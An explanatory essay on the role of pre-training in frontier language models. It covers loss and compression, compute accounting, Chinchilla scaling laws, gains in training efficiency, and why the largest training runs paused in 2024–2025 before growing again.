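# The role of pre-training in frontier AI as data centres reach hundred-billion-dollar scale

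## What pre-training is and what its decline could mean

Pre-training is the first stage in building a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A neural network processes trillions of words of text and learns to predict what comes next, and every later stage of training starts from the resulting model. For years the surest way to get a better model was to pre-train a larger network on more text with more chips. From late 2024, another kind of training, reinforcement learning, began to bring large gains in mathematics and programming, and many people said that pre-training was finished or nearly so. Meanwhile, the companies that train these models were planning single data centres that would cost more than $100 billion. People use the phrase "pre-training is dead" loosely, and some of the things they mean by it are compatible with building these data centres.

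### From raw text to a finished model

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 200,000, a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. During pre-training, software runs the model over a passage, compares its probabilities with the tokens that follow, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that makes the real text more probable. The method can use so much text because nobody has to label it or write questions about it.

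Most frontier laboratories publish little about their training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is an exception, and describes how the model of that name was trained. The model was first trained on 30 trillion tokens, more than half of them computer code and the rest mostly scientific material and general web text. It was then trained on another 3.55 trillion tokens from the same corpus, in longer passages and with a larger share of science and mathematics. Developers now call this second stage mid-training. Since the task is still next-token prediction, mid-training can reasonably be treated as the last part of pre-training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a much smaller open model, also groups the two stages together as base-model training, with 7.1 trillion tokens of pre-training and about 100 billion of mid-training.

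Pre-training produces a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France and getting back more quiz questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because one quiz question usually follows another in the training text.

Everything after this point is post-training, which usually begins with fine-tuning on examples. Developers train the base model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same next-token method, and its parameters shift towards responses of that kind. The resulting model answers a question instead of continuing it. Verma points out that imitation can at best match whoever wrote the examples. Many developers also use preference tuning, which pushes the model towards whichever of two answers people like better.

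Reinforcement learning does not use example answers. The version with verifiable rewards needs a model that can already make a passable attempt, a set of tasks, and a program that checks the outcome, such as whether a number matches or code passes its tests. The model makes several attempts at each task, and the program scores them. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored above the average for that task and lowers it for those below it. This works only if some attempts are better than others. In one of Verma's runs, every attempt failed, so the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps and the model learned nothing.

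The later stages usually follow a set order, but developers can change it. Microsoft AI went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no worked examples of reasoning in between, and trained three specialist models: one for science and competitive programming, one for long coding tasks with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' output and finished with a short final round of reinforcement learning.

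Inference means using a trained model to generate tokens one at a time from a prompt, without changing its parameters. It includes both answering customers' requests and generating the attempts used in reinforcement learning. Verma finds that, at scale, generating these attempts takes more compute than updating the parameters. A company can therefore be using part of a data centre for training even if all the chips there run only inference.

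### Loss

Developers measure the progress of pre-training by the loss. To calculate it, they take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take minus the natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. Here is the calculation for the text "Snow is white.", with made-up probabilities.

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural logarithm |
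|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| is | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| white | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The right-hand column adds up to 6.91, and dividing by the four tokens gives a loss of 1.73. A second model that gave "white" a probability of 0.90, and matched the first on everything else, would have a lower, and therefore better, loss of 1.58. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. The first model's perplexity is about 5.6, which means that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five or six tokens.

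Most of the loss in this example comes from the first word. No amount of training would remove all of that loss, because a text could begin in many other ways. Real text is always somewhat unpredictable, and this sets a minimum loss. The rest of the loss, which a larger model or more data could still remove, is called the reducible loss.

A model can also lower its loss on a text by memorising it, so the loss that matters is on held-out text, which the developer has kept out of the training data. Microsoft AI uses nearly 40 collections of held-out text, some of which it commissioned from outside experts so that no copy would exist on the web. It prefers loss to exam-style tests at this stage partly because loss takes little compute to measure, and partly because a base model can know the material and still fail an exam, for example because it hasn't learned how multiple-choice questions work.

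### Why prediction is compression

The loss can also be read as the size of a compressed file. The idea goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1948, and a method called arithmetic coding makes it practical. To encode the same sentence, the method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first token a slice as wide as its probability, so "Snow" gets a slice 0.01 wide. It then divides that slice among the possible second tokens in the same way, keeps the part for "is", and repeats the process for the remaining tokens. After four tokens the remaining slice is 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.001 wide. Any number inside it identifies the whole sentence, and writing down such a number takes about ten binary digits (bits), because 2 to the power of 10 is roughly 1,000. Stored as ordinary characters, the sentence would take 112 bits. A recipient with the same model can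 repeat the divisions and recover the sentence exactly.

Better predictions leave a wider slice, which needs fewer digits. The number of bits is the sum of the model's losses, converted to different units, so training a model to minimise its loss is training it to compress as much as possible, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) put it in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed news articles from 2026 with open models released the year before. The standard program gzip needed 3.03 bits for each byte of text, while a model with 0.6 billion parameters needed 0.80 and one with 14 billion needed 0.60. These figures exclude the size of the model, which the recipient must also have. Greene estimates that even the smallest model would have to compress nearly 3 gigabytes of text before it beat an ordinary compression program with its own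 size included.

Compressing text well takes intelligence because it requires finding whatever makes the text predictable, which includes much more than spelling and grammar. To give a high probability to the last word of "the capital of Australia is Canberra", a model must have learned that fact. Being able to calculate helps it predict the last line of a worked calculation, and having followed the clues would help it predict the page of a detective story that names the murderer. Delétang and colleagues found that some of what a model learns carries over to quite different data. Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed speech recordings to 16.4 per cent of their size, compared with 30.3 per cent for a format designed for audio. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the essay in which the company published its own loss figures,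 and describes most of modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor.

The argument shows that knowledge and reasoning would lower the loss, but not that a given fall in loss came from them. The loss is an average that counts every token equally, including commas, so a model could improve a good deal on formatting and stock phrases without getting any better at hard problems. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports a straight-line relation between compression and ability. This is encouraging, but it is an observed pattern and could stop being linear.

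Measuring compression in bits per byte also allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens. Their losses are not directly comparable because each model averages over a different number of tokens. When Microsoft AI compared six base models on held-out code in bits per byte, the worst scored 0.259 and the best 0.240, a spread of about 7 per cent. Differences that look tiny on a chart of losses may therefore separate models that developers regard as quite different.

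### Counting the computation

The cost of training, in the sense that matters for most of the arguments about scale, is training compute: the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple rule gives a good estimate. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens,

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter needed to train on one token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, counts two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, when a token passes through the network. A pass in the other direction, to work out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much computation, which adds four more. The rule ignores some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the passage.

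For Microsoft's model, D is 30 trillion. N counts only the parameters used to process each token, which is 34.7 billion of the network's 962 billion. The main pre-training run therefore took about 6 × 34.7 billion × 30 trillion, or 6.2 × 10²⁴, operations. Microsoft AI ran it on 8,192 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieved about 20 per cent of that peak. At that rate, the run would take roughly 18 days.

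Fine-tuning follows the same formula with far fewer tokens. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token, because the model has to generate attempts as well as learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate an attempt, another to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and then the usual training computation, for a total of about 10 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. The difference in chip time is even larger, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text token by token than when they process a whole passage at once. A figure for reinforcement learning's share of compute can therefore mean its share of operations or its share of chip time, which are rather different.

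### What "pre-training is dead" could mean

Sometimes the claim that pre-training is dead means that the loss no longer falls as training compute grows, or falls noticeably more slowly than scaling laws (formulas fitted to earlier runs) predict. If a laboratory used ten times the compute and got about the same held-out loss, pre-training would be dead in a plain technical sense. Showing that each improvement takes more compute than the last would not establish this, because scaling laws already predict diminishing returns.

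Other people accept that the loss is falling but doubt that a lower loss still yields a more capable model after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The later stages might have supplied the same abilities anyway, or the remaining gains in prediction might be mostly in things no user cares about. Developers don't assume that a lower loss means a better finished model. They usually make the adjustments to the parameters smaller and smaller towards the end of pre-training, but Microsoft AI shrank them less than is common because it found that this gave better results after reinforcement learning.

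Decline could also mean that pre-training accounts for a smaller share of the compute and of the gains. This is probably what most people had in mind in 2025, and it is easy to confuse with absolute decline. Suppose a company uses 90 units of compute on pre-training and 10 on reinforcement learning, and a few years later uses 450 and 500. Pre-training's share of the compute has fallen from 90 per cent to 47 per cent, even though the amount has grown fivefold. Its share of the gains is harder to determine and needn't follow its share of the compute. If reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model, part of the improvement comes from both stages together, and there may be no clear way to divide it between them.

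Finally, pre-training could keep working well but stop growing if data or money ran short. In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that pre-training as the field knew it would end for lack of data. Money could run short even with plenty of text left, if investors decided that the next improvement was not worth its price.

A person can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another without contradiction, and people who follow the subject closely do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training, but also describes pre-training as improving again. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, holds that pre-training never stopped working and merely became boring while reinforcement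 learning took the attention. Someone who expects usable text to run out within a few years could agree with both about every model trained so far.

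## How loss falls with compute and with better methods

Before developers pay for a large training run, they fit a scaling law to many smaller runs and use it to predict the loss of the large one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published the version that most people now start from. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the final losses:

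L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens. E is the minimum loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the penalty for a limited network, since a model with N parameters can't represent every pattern in the text however long it trains. B/D^β is the penalty for limited training text. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. With an exponent of 0.35, for example, ten times as many parameters remove 55 per cent of the first penalty. The sum of the two penalties is the reducible loss.

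### Why size and data grow together

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed amount of compute. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so doubling the network means halving the text. A larger network lowers the first penalty and raises the second, and the best split is the point where a slightly larger network would gain exactly as much as it lost. Making N one per cent larger lowers the first penalty by about α per cent of itself, and making D one per cent smaller raises the second by about β per cent of itself. At the best split, therefore,

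α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

As compute increases, both sides of this equation have to shrink together. Because α and β are nearly equal, N and D must grow at nearly the same rate. Compute depends on their product, so each grows roughly as the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the network should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. Developers call a model with this balance compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues also reached this result without the formula. In one experiment, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each budget, and looked for the size with the lowest loss.

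In the earlier *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had instead advised spending most extra compute on a larger network. By their exponents, ten times the compute called for a network more than five times larger but less than twice as much text. They also showed that loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their formulas had no floor E, so they predicted that every tenfold increase in compute would cut the whole loss by about 11 per cent, though they noted that the curve would have to flatten eventually.

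Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the small size of most of Kaplan's models and partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower this rate during a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every run, so they took their losses for short runs from the middle of long ones, before the rate had come down. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) tested the learning-rate explanation and found that it made little difference to the scaling law. Larger errors came from a warm-up phase that was too long for small models and from training settings that were not tuned separately for each model size.

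The correction mattered because developers had followed Kaplan's advice. Gopher, a DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher. It was also much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that the new balance between parameters and tokens reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for the much larger PaLM.

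### What ten times the compute buys

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's other results, and the cause was a fitting program that had stopped too early. The new fit is

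L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla had. Here are its predictions at that ratio for four sizes of training run.

| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 0.29 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 0.095 | 1.912 | |
| 10²⁶ | 0.91 trillion | 18 trillion | 0.063 | 1.880 | 0.032 |
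| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 0.042 | 1.859 | 0.021 |
| 10²⁸ | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion | 0.028 | 1.845 | 0.014 |

Increasing compute from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations lowers the reducible loss by 34 per cent and the total loss by 1.1 per cent. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute.

Spending ten times as much reduces the total loss by only 1 per cent, and the next tenfold increase will reduce it by even less. This supports the view that pre-training is nearly finished. However, even a perfect predictor would score only 3.3 per cent better than the model in the second row, so someone who thinks pre-training has a long way to go can point out that the 1 per cent is about a third of all the improvement that was still possible. Both sides are reading the table correctly, but they disagree about how much that third of the reducible loss is worth, which the formula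 doesn't measure.

These numbers are illustrative, because the constants come from small, old models trained with thousands of times less compute than 10²⁶ operations. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, which is larger than the whole predicted fall of 0.021. The percentage falls are more reliable than the absolute losses, since the older, faulty constants give a fall of 29 per cent in reducible loss and 1.7 per cent in total loss.

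The general shape of the law has survived several tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compared three versions of the original model sizes, which differed by up to 15 per cent, and found that the recommended number of tokens per parameter barely changed. But a formula that fits past runs almost perfectly can still predict much larger ones poorly. In *Skaling* (2026), the Hoffmann formula fitted the data closely, but in one test its error far beyond the fitted range was 9.82, against 1.57 for a variant that ties the effects of model size and data together. In another test the two did about equally well.

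### Sparse models and small models

Hoffmann and colleagues studied dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Most of the large open models of 2026 are mixture-of-experts models, in which large parts of the network are divided into many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Compute depends on the active parameters, those used for that token, but the rest still let the model store more knowledge. The compute estimate for Microsoft AI's model therefore counted only a small part of its network.

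Sparsity makes a given amount of compute go further. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight at a time. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) attributes this design to the finding that adding experts at fixed compute consistently lowered the loss on held-out text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an unrelated family of open models, in which a model with 4 billion active parameters out of 36 billion scores within a few points of a dense 32-billion model on every benchmark. The chips still have to store all the experts. DeepSeek V4 Pro activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, but its files take up 865 gigabytes (Willison, *DeepSeek V4*, 2026). For such models, N could mean either the total or the active parameter count, so the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter has no obvious meaning.

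Developers also depart from the rule on purpose. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. The rule does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards, so a company that expects heavy use will train a smaller model for much longer. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter member of the K2 Horizon family trained on about 22 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter.

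The re-fitted formula gives a rough estimate of that trade-off, although it may not hold at such an extreme ratio. It predicts a loss of about 2.03 for the 7-billion model. A compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with an eighth of the training compute, but it would have 31 billion parameters and need about 4.5 times as much compute to run. At two operations per parameter for each generated token, the smaller model's savings in use exceed its extra training compute after about 17 trillion tokens. The smaller model therefore seems an easy choice if it will be widely used. Training small models this way makes a released model's parameter count a poor guide to how much pre-training went into it. It also means that a laboratory can use much more compute without getting the full fall in loss that the table predicts.

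### Slower growth and smaller returns

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in early 2026 that people confuse three things when they discuss a slowdown. The first is the scaling law itself, which he thinks may well still hold without even a kink in the curve. The second is the yearly growth in pre-training compute, which by his estimate had fallen from more than tenfold to less than threefold for frontier models. The third is the practical value of each tenfold increase in compute, which he thinks has also declined, possibly because the models had already trained on all the books and had only things like Reddit comments left to add. He thinks larger pre-training runs contribute roughly half as much to AI progress as they did in the years before GPT-4, though the decline may be temporary.

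Ord's explanation for the falling value fits a real gap in the formula. D counts tokens and assumes that each new one is as useful as the last. If a laboratory has to fill out its data with worse text, the law can hold perfectly for any fixed mixture while the actual returns decline. (Whether good text is running out is a separate question.)

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, replies that a scaling law predicts loss for a given amount of compute, not how much compute anyone will use or when. He expected models with 100 to 400 times the compute of the best ones then in use to arrive by about 2029 to 2031. By his count, that increase is slightly larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the strongest models of late 2025 were only about half such a step beyond GPT-4. Under the re-fitted formula, 100 to 400 times the compute would remove 56 to 66 per cent of the reducible loss.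 However, Nesov expects a shortage of text to cause problems along the way.

Nesov and Ord disagree less than they seem to. Nesov's figure, spread over five years, comes to between 2.5 and 3.3 times a year, which is close to the slower pace that Ord describes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the longer trend for the most compute-intensive models at about 5 times a year, so Nesov and Ord both expect slower growth than in the past. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how much each step up in compute is worth, and there is little evidence on that.

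*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) tested two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models on difficult knowledge questions. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 7.6 points in the older generation and 14.8 in the newer one, although the gains began to shrink among the largest of the new models. The comparison uses parameters rather than compute and covers only knowledge, and differences in post-training may explain part of the result. Still, it is some evidence that better data and methods can raise the return on scale.

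### Better methods as extra compute

A better training method lets a developer reach the same loss with less compute, so researchers express its value as a multiplier. If the new method needs 10 units of compute to match the old one's loss with 50, the multiplier is 5. Effective compute is actual compute times this multiplier, with the multiplier measured against a fixed older method. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines growth in actual compute of about 4.5 times a year with gains from better methods of about 3 times a year, and concludes that effective compute for pre-training was growing by more than 10 times a year. In the table above, that would mean moving down a row every year.

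The largest recent claim comes from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reports matching leading open base models with a small fraction of their compute. Magic trained four models, each with about ten times the compute of the one before, up to roughly 10²⁴ operations. It measured their loss in bits per byte on held-out text and fitted a curve. It then used the curve to estimate how much compute its own recipe would need to match each open model's score, and compared that with the compute the open model had used.

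The code test used Magic's own software and private code bought from other start-ups. The research test used recent papers with few citations. For mathematics, Magic had Kimi K3 write step-by-step solutions to private problems and kept only the correct ones. Magic removed any document that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data, and had another company, Fireworks, check the scores of the open models.

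| Open base model | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29× | 24× | 72× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48× | 45× | 127× |
| Kimi K2 | 31× | 41× | 58× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 47× | 35× | 15× |

Magic puts the cost of matching DeepSeek V4 Pro at about $0.5 million. It then trained a model with ten times more compute, for about $4 million, and that model beat all the open models Magic had tested. Magic estimates that reaching the same level with DeepSeek's recipe would cost over $100 million.

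This is Magic's own result, and the design seems careful, but the multipliers vary a lot with the test. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, the multiplier is 120 on computer science papers and 21 on mathematics papers. Part of the gain comes from deciding what the model should be good at, because Magic chose training data that favours software and AI research and gives less weight to subjects such as local news and sport. Scores also improve slowly with compute, so a small error in a score changes the multiplier a lot. On private code, ten times the compute lowered Magic's score only from 0.202 to 0.194, so an error of 1 per cent would change the multiplier by a factor of about 1.8.

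The open models may also have been trained well past the compute-optimal point to make them cheaper to run. The comparison would count that choice as inefficiency, which came to a factor of eight in the example of the 7-billion-parameter model. A gain of more than ten times is still plausible, but these problems make 127 times a poor estimate to plan with.

Two other laboratories reported more efficient recipes in 2026. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports an improvement of about 2.5 times over Kimi K2, which it attributes to changes in how information flows through the network, a sparser mixture of experts that uses 16 of 896 experts at a time, and better training and data recipes. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute, based on a scaling law fitted to a series of small models. Magic interprets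 Meta's results as a gain of 3.3 times over Kimi K2. Dividing Magic's own multipliers over Kimi K2 by 2.5 and 3.3 puts its recipe ahead of the other two by roughly 9 to 23 times, though the gains come from different tests and dividing them may not be valid.

### How fast methods improve

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has estimated from published models that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of nearly 3 a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4. Other methods give very different answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for pairs of models in which a later one matched an earlier one with less compute. It found yearly reductions by factors of between 2 and 400, with a median of about 10, but calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic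 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each level of a benchmark index with the least compute. It estimates a factor of 60 a year, though this measures how quickly followers catch up.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, make the most serious objection to the standard estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations of the period from small models one at a time and measured how much compute each had saved. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but all the innovations together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9.

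Gundlach and colleagues argue that the missing efficiency comes from methods that help more at larger scale. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. The transformer then replaced them. In the experiments, its advantage over the LSTM was 7.9 times at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one that needed more compute. Although the switch happened only once, the advantage kept growing as developers built larger transformers, which looked in the statistics like a steady stream of new ideas. The researchers attribute 88 per cent of the progress they can account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

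The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the argument depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's data also include many models of different sizes from after 2018, which should in principle make it possible to separate the effect of scale from the effect of time, but compute and dates rise together so closely that the separation is noisy. Gundlach's later paper, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress of about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same.

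That condition may account for much of the disagreement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, argues that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core method since 2018 amount to less than a factor of 10, or about 30 per cent a year. It checks this against nanochat, a small modern model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at a 600th of the cost. It roughly divides that saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from software optimisation and 8 from better data. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI now also suspects that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data, but still thinks the overall rate is several times a year and possibly ten or more.

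It is therefore reasonable to assume that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 a year when all improvements are counted, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. A factor of 3 is probably too high for improvements in the learning method alone.

### Whether efficiency makes large clusters unnecessary

Each time a strong model turns out to be cheap, some people conclude that the largest data centres are a waste of money, as they did after DeepSeek R1 in early 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an estimate of $5.6 million for training R1's base model, excluding earlier research and test runs. In September 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash overtook a DeepSeek model three times its size on a benchmark index, at about a quarter of the price per token. 24/7 Wall St. wrote in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash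 beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) that this "undercuts the compute-scaling logic funding the AI infrastructure trade".

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, so a company that only wants to match last year's best open model may soon need a few million dollars and no giant cluster. But companies with giant clusters can use these methods too, and so far they have mostly used the compute they save to train larger models. Magic matched the open models and immediately trained with ten times more compute. Moonshot used a recipe that was 2.5 times more efficient to train a model that activates 104 billion parameters per token, up from 32 billion in Kimi K2. It didn't discount the new model, and according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it had to pause new subscriptions for lack of compute. Meta announced its tenfold saving in the same post as its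 investment in Hyperion, a new data centre. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while their methods presumably improve as well.

This evidence shows how companies use efficiency gains, but they could all be making the same mistake. The scaling law doesn't imply the stronger claim that better methods make a large cluster more valuable. Suppose a new recipe is ten times more efficient. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ actual operations now has the effect of going from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ in the table. The loss falls by 0.014 instead of 0.021, so by this measure the extra chips add less value than they did before the improvement.

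The claim can still be true if a small fall in loss at the frontier is worth more money than a larger fall was earlier. This might happen if the small fall lets a model finish whole jobs that earlier models always failed partway through. Greater efficiency can also make some abilities achievable for the first time. If a useful ability takes 10²⁸ operations with the old method and the largest cluster can manage 10²⁷, a tenfold efficiency gain would let that cluster produce it.

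The new methods may work better at larger scale, as the transformer did. If so, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues, the apparent gains from methods would have been much smaller without growth in compute. Efficiency and large clusters would then depend on each other, and the companies with the most chips would benefit most from each discovery. But Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern only for the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The other post-2017 changes they tested at several scales gave about the same saving at every size, and Magic reports that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve large ones at all. The laboratories haven't published the experiments that would show which pattern their newest methods follow.

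## Why the largest training runs paused in 2024 and 2025 and then grew again

The use of bigger training runs paused in the models that led the field, although the compute behind the very largest models kept growing. GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI released it in March 2023. For two and a half years after that, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The very largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat the best of their rivals.

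The laboratories say little about these runs, so the evidence varies in reliability. The table marks information as "disclosed" if the company or its staff stated it publicly, "estimated" if outsiders worked it out, and "rumoured" if it comes from leaks, unnamed sources or guesswork.

| Announced | Model | Pre-training | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Estimated |
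| September 2024 to August 2025 | o1, o3 and GPT-5 | Same base model as GPT-4o, from May 2024 | Rumoured |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | A new run, aiming for ten times the scale of GPT-4 | Disclosed |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Less training compute than GPT-4.5 | Estimated |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | A large gain from better pre-training | Disclosed |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos | A larger model than Anthropic's Opus line | Rumoured |
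| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 ("Spud") | A new base model | Disclosed |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips | Disclosed |

### GPT-4.5 and the end of easy scaling

The figure for GPT-4 comes from leaked data that, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, suggest OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chips averaged a third of that, the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

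In November 2024, The Information reported that GPT-4's successor, codenamed Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were also getting less than they had hoped from their newest large models. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and they led to many headlines about the end of scaling. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. By OpenAI staff's convention, each whole number in the GPT series stood for about 100 times more compute, so half a number stood for about ten times more.

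The GPT-4.5 run was difficult to engineer, but it worked. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes from a video in which OpenAI's engineers discussed it. No single cluster had enough chips for another tenfold jump, so they had to spread the run across several. At one point their status tracker showed about two years remaining, but the estimate fell as they fixed problems. They also found that progress was now limited partly by data, whereas up to GPT-4 it had been limited mainly by compute.

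None of the people quoted says that scaling laws had stopped working. One calls predictable test loss a defining feature of the GPT series and credits the slightly lower loss with GPT-4.5's common sense and feel for nuance. OpenAI published no loss figures at the time, so outsiders could not check these claims. If the speakers were right, loss fell as predicted, but the improvement was less useful to users than people had hoped.

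GPT-4.5 was apparently not worth its price. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned when he announced the model that it was giant and expensive and would not top the benchmarks. He also wrote that the company had run out of GPUs and could not yet offer it to all its subscribers. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Lockwood considers GPT-4.5 strong evidence against scaling laws.

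That verdict seems too strong, because people were comparing GPT-4.5 with reasoning models. OpenAI had been selling its first, o1, since late 2024. GPT-4.5 had far more pre-training than its predecessors but lacked the reinforcement learning that made o1 good at mathematics and programming, and OpenAI never released a version with both. GPT-4.5 supports the weaker claim that by early 2025, a tenfold increase in pre-training was no longer enough on its own to make a model that people would pay a large premium for.

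OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 quickly. When it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API in July. It said GPT-4.1 performed about as well or better on many tasks, at much lower cost and latency.

### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run

If GPT-5 had followed the scaling pattern of earlier GPT models, its training would have taken on the order of 10²⁷ operations. It was released in August 2025, and Epoch AI concluded that it had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first model in the series to use less than its predecessor.

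Epoch AI attributes the pause to advances in post-training. Until late 2024, companies used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training on most language models. New techniques for training reasoning models then made post-training much more productive, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a company use a tenth of the pre-training compute and get the same performance.

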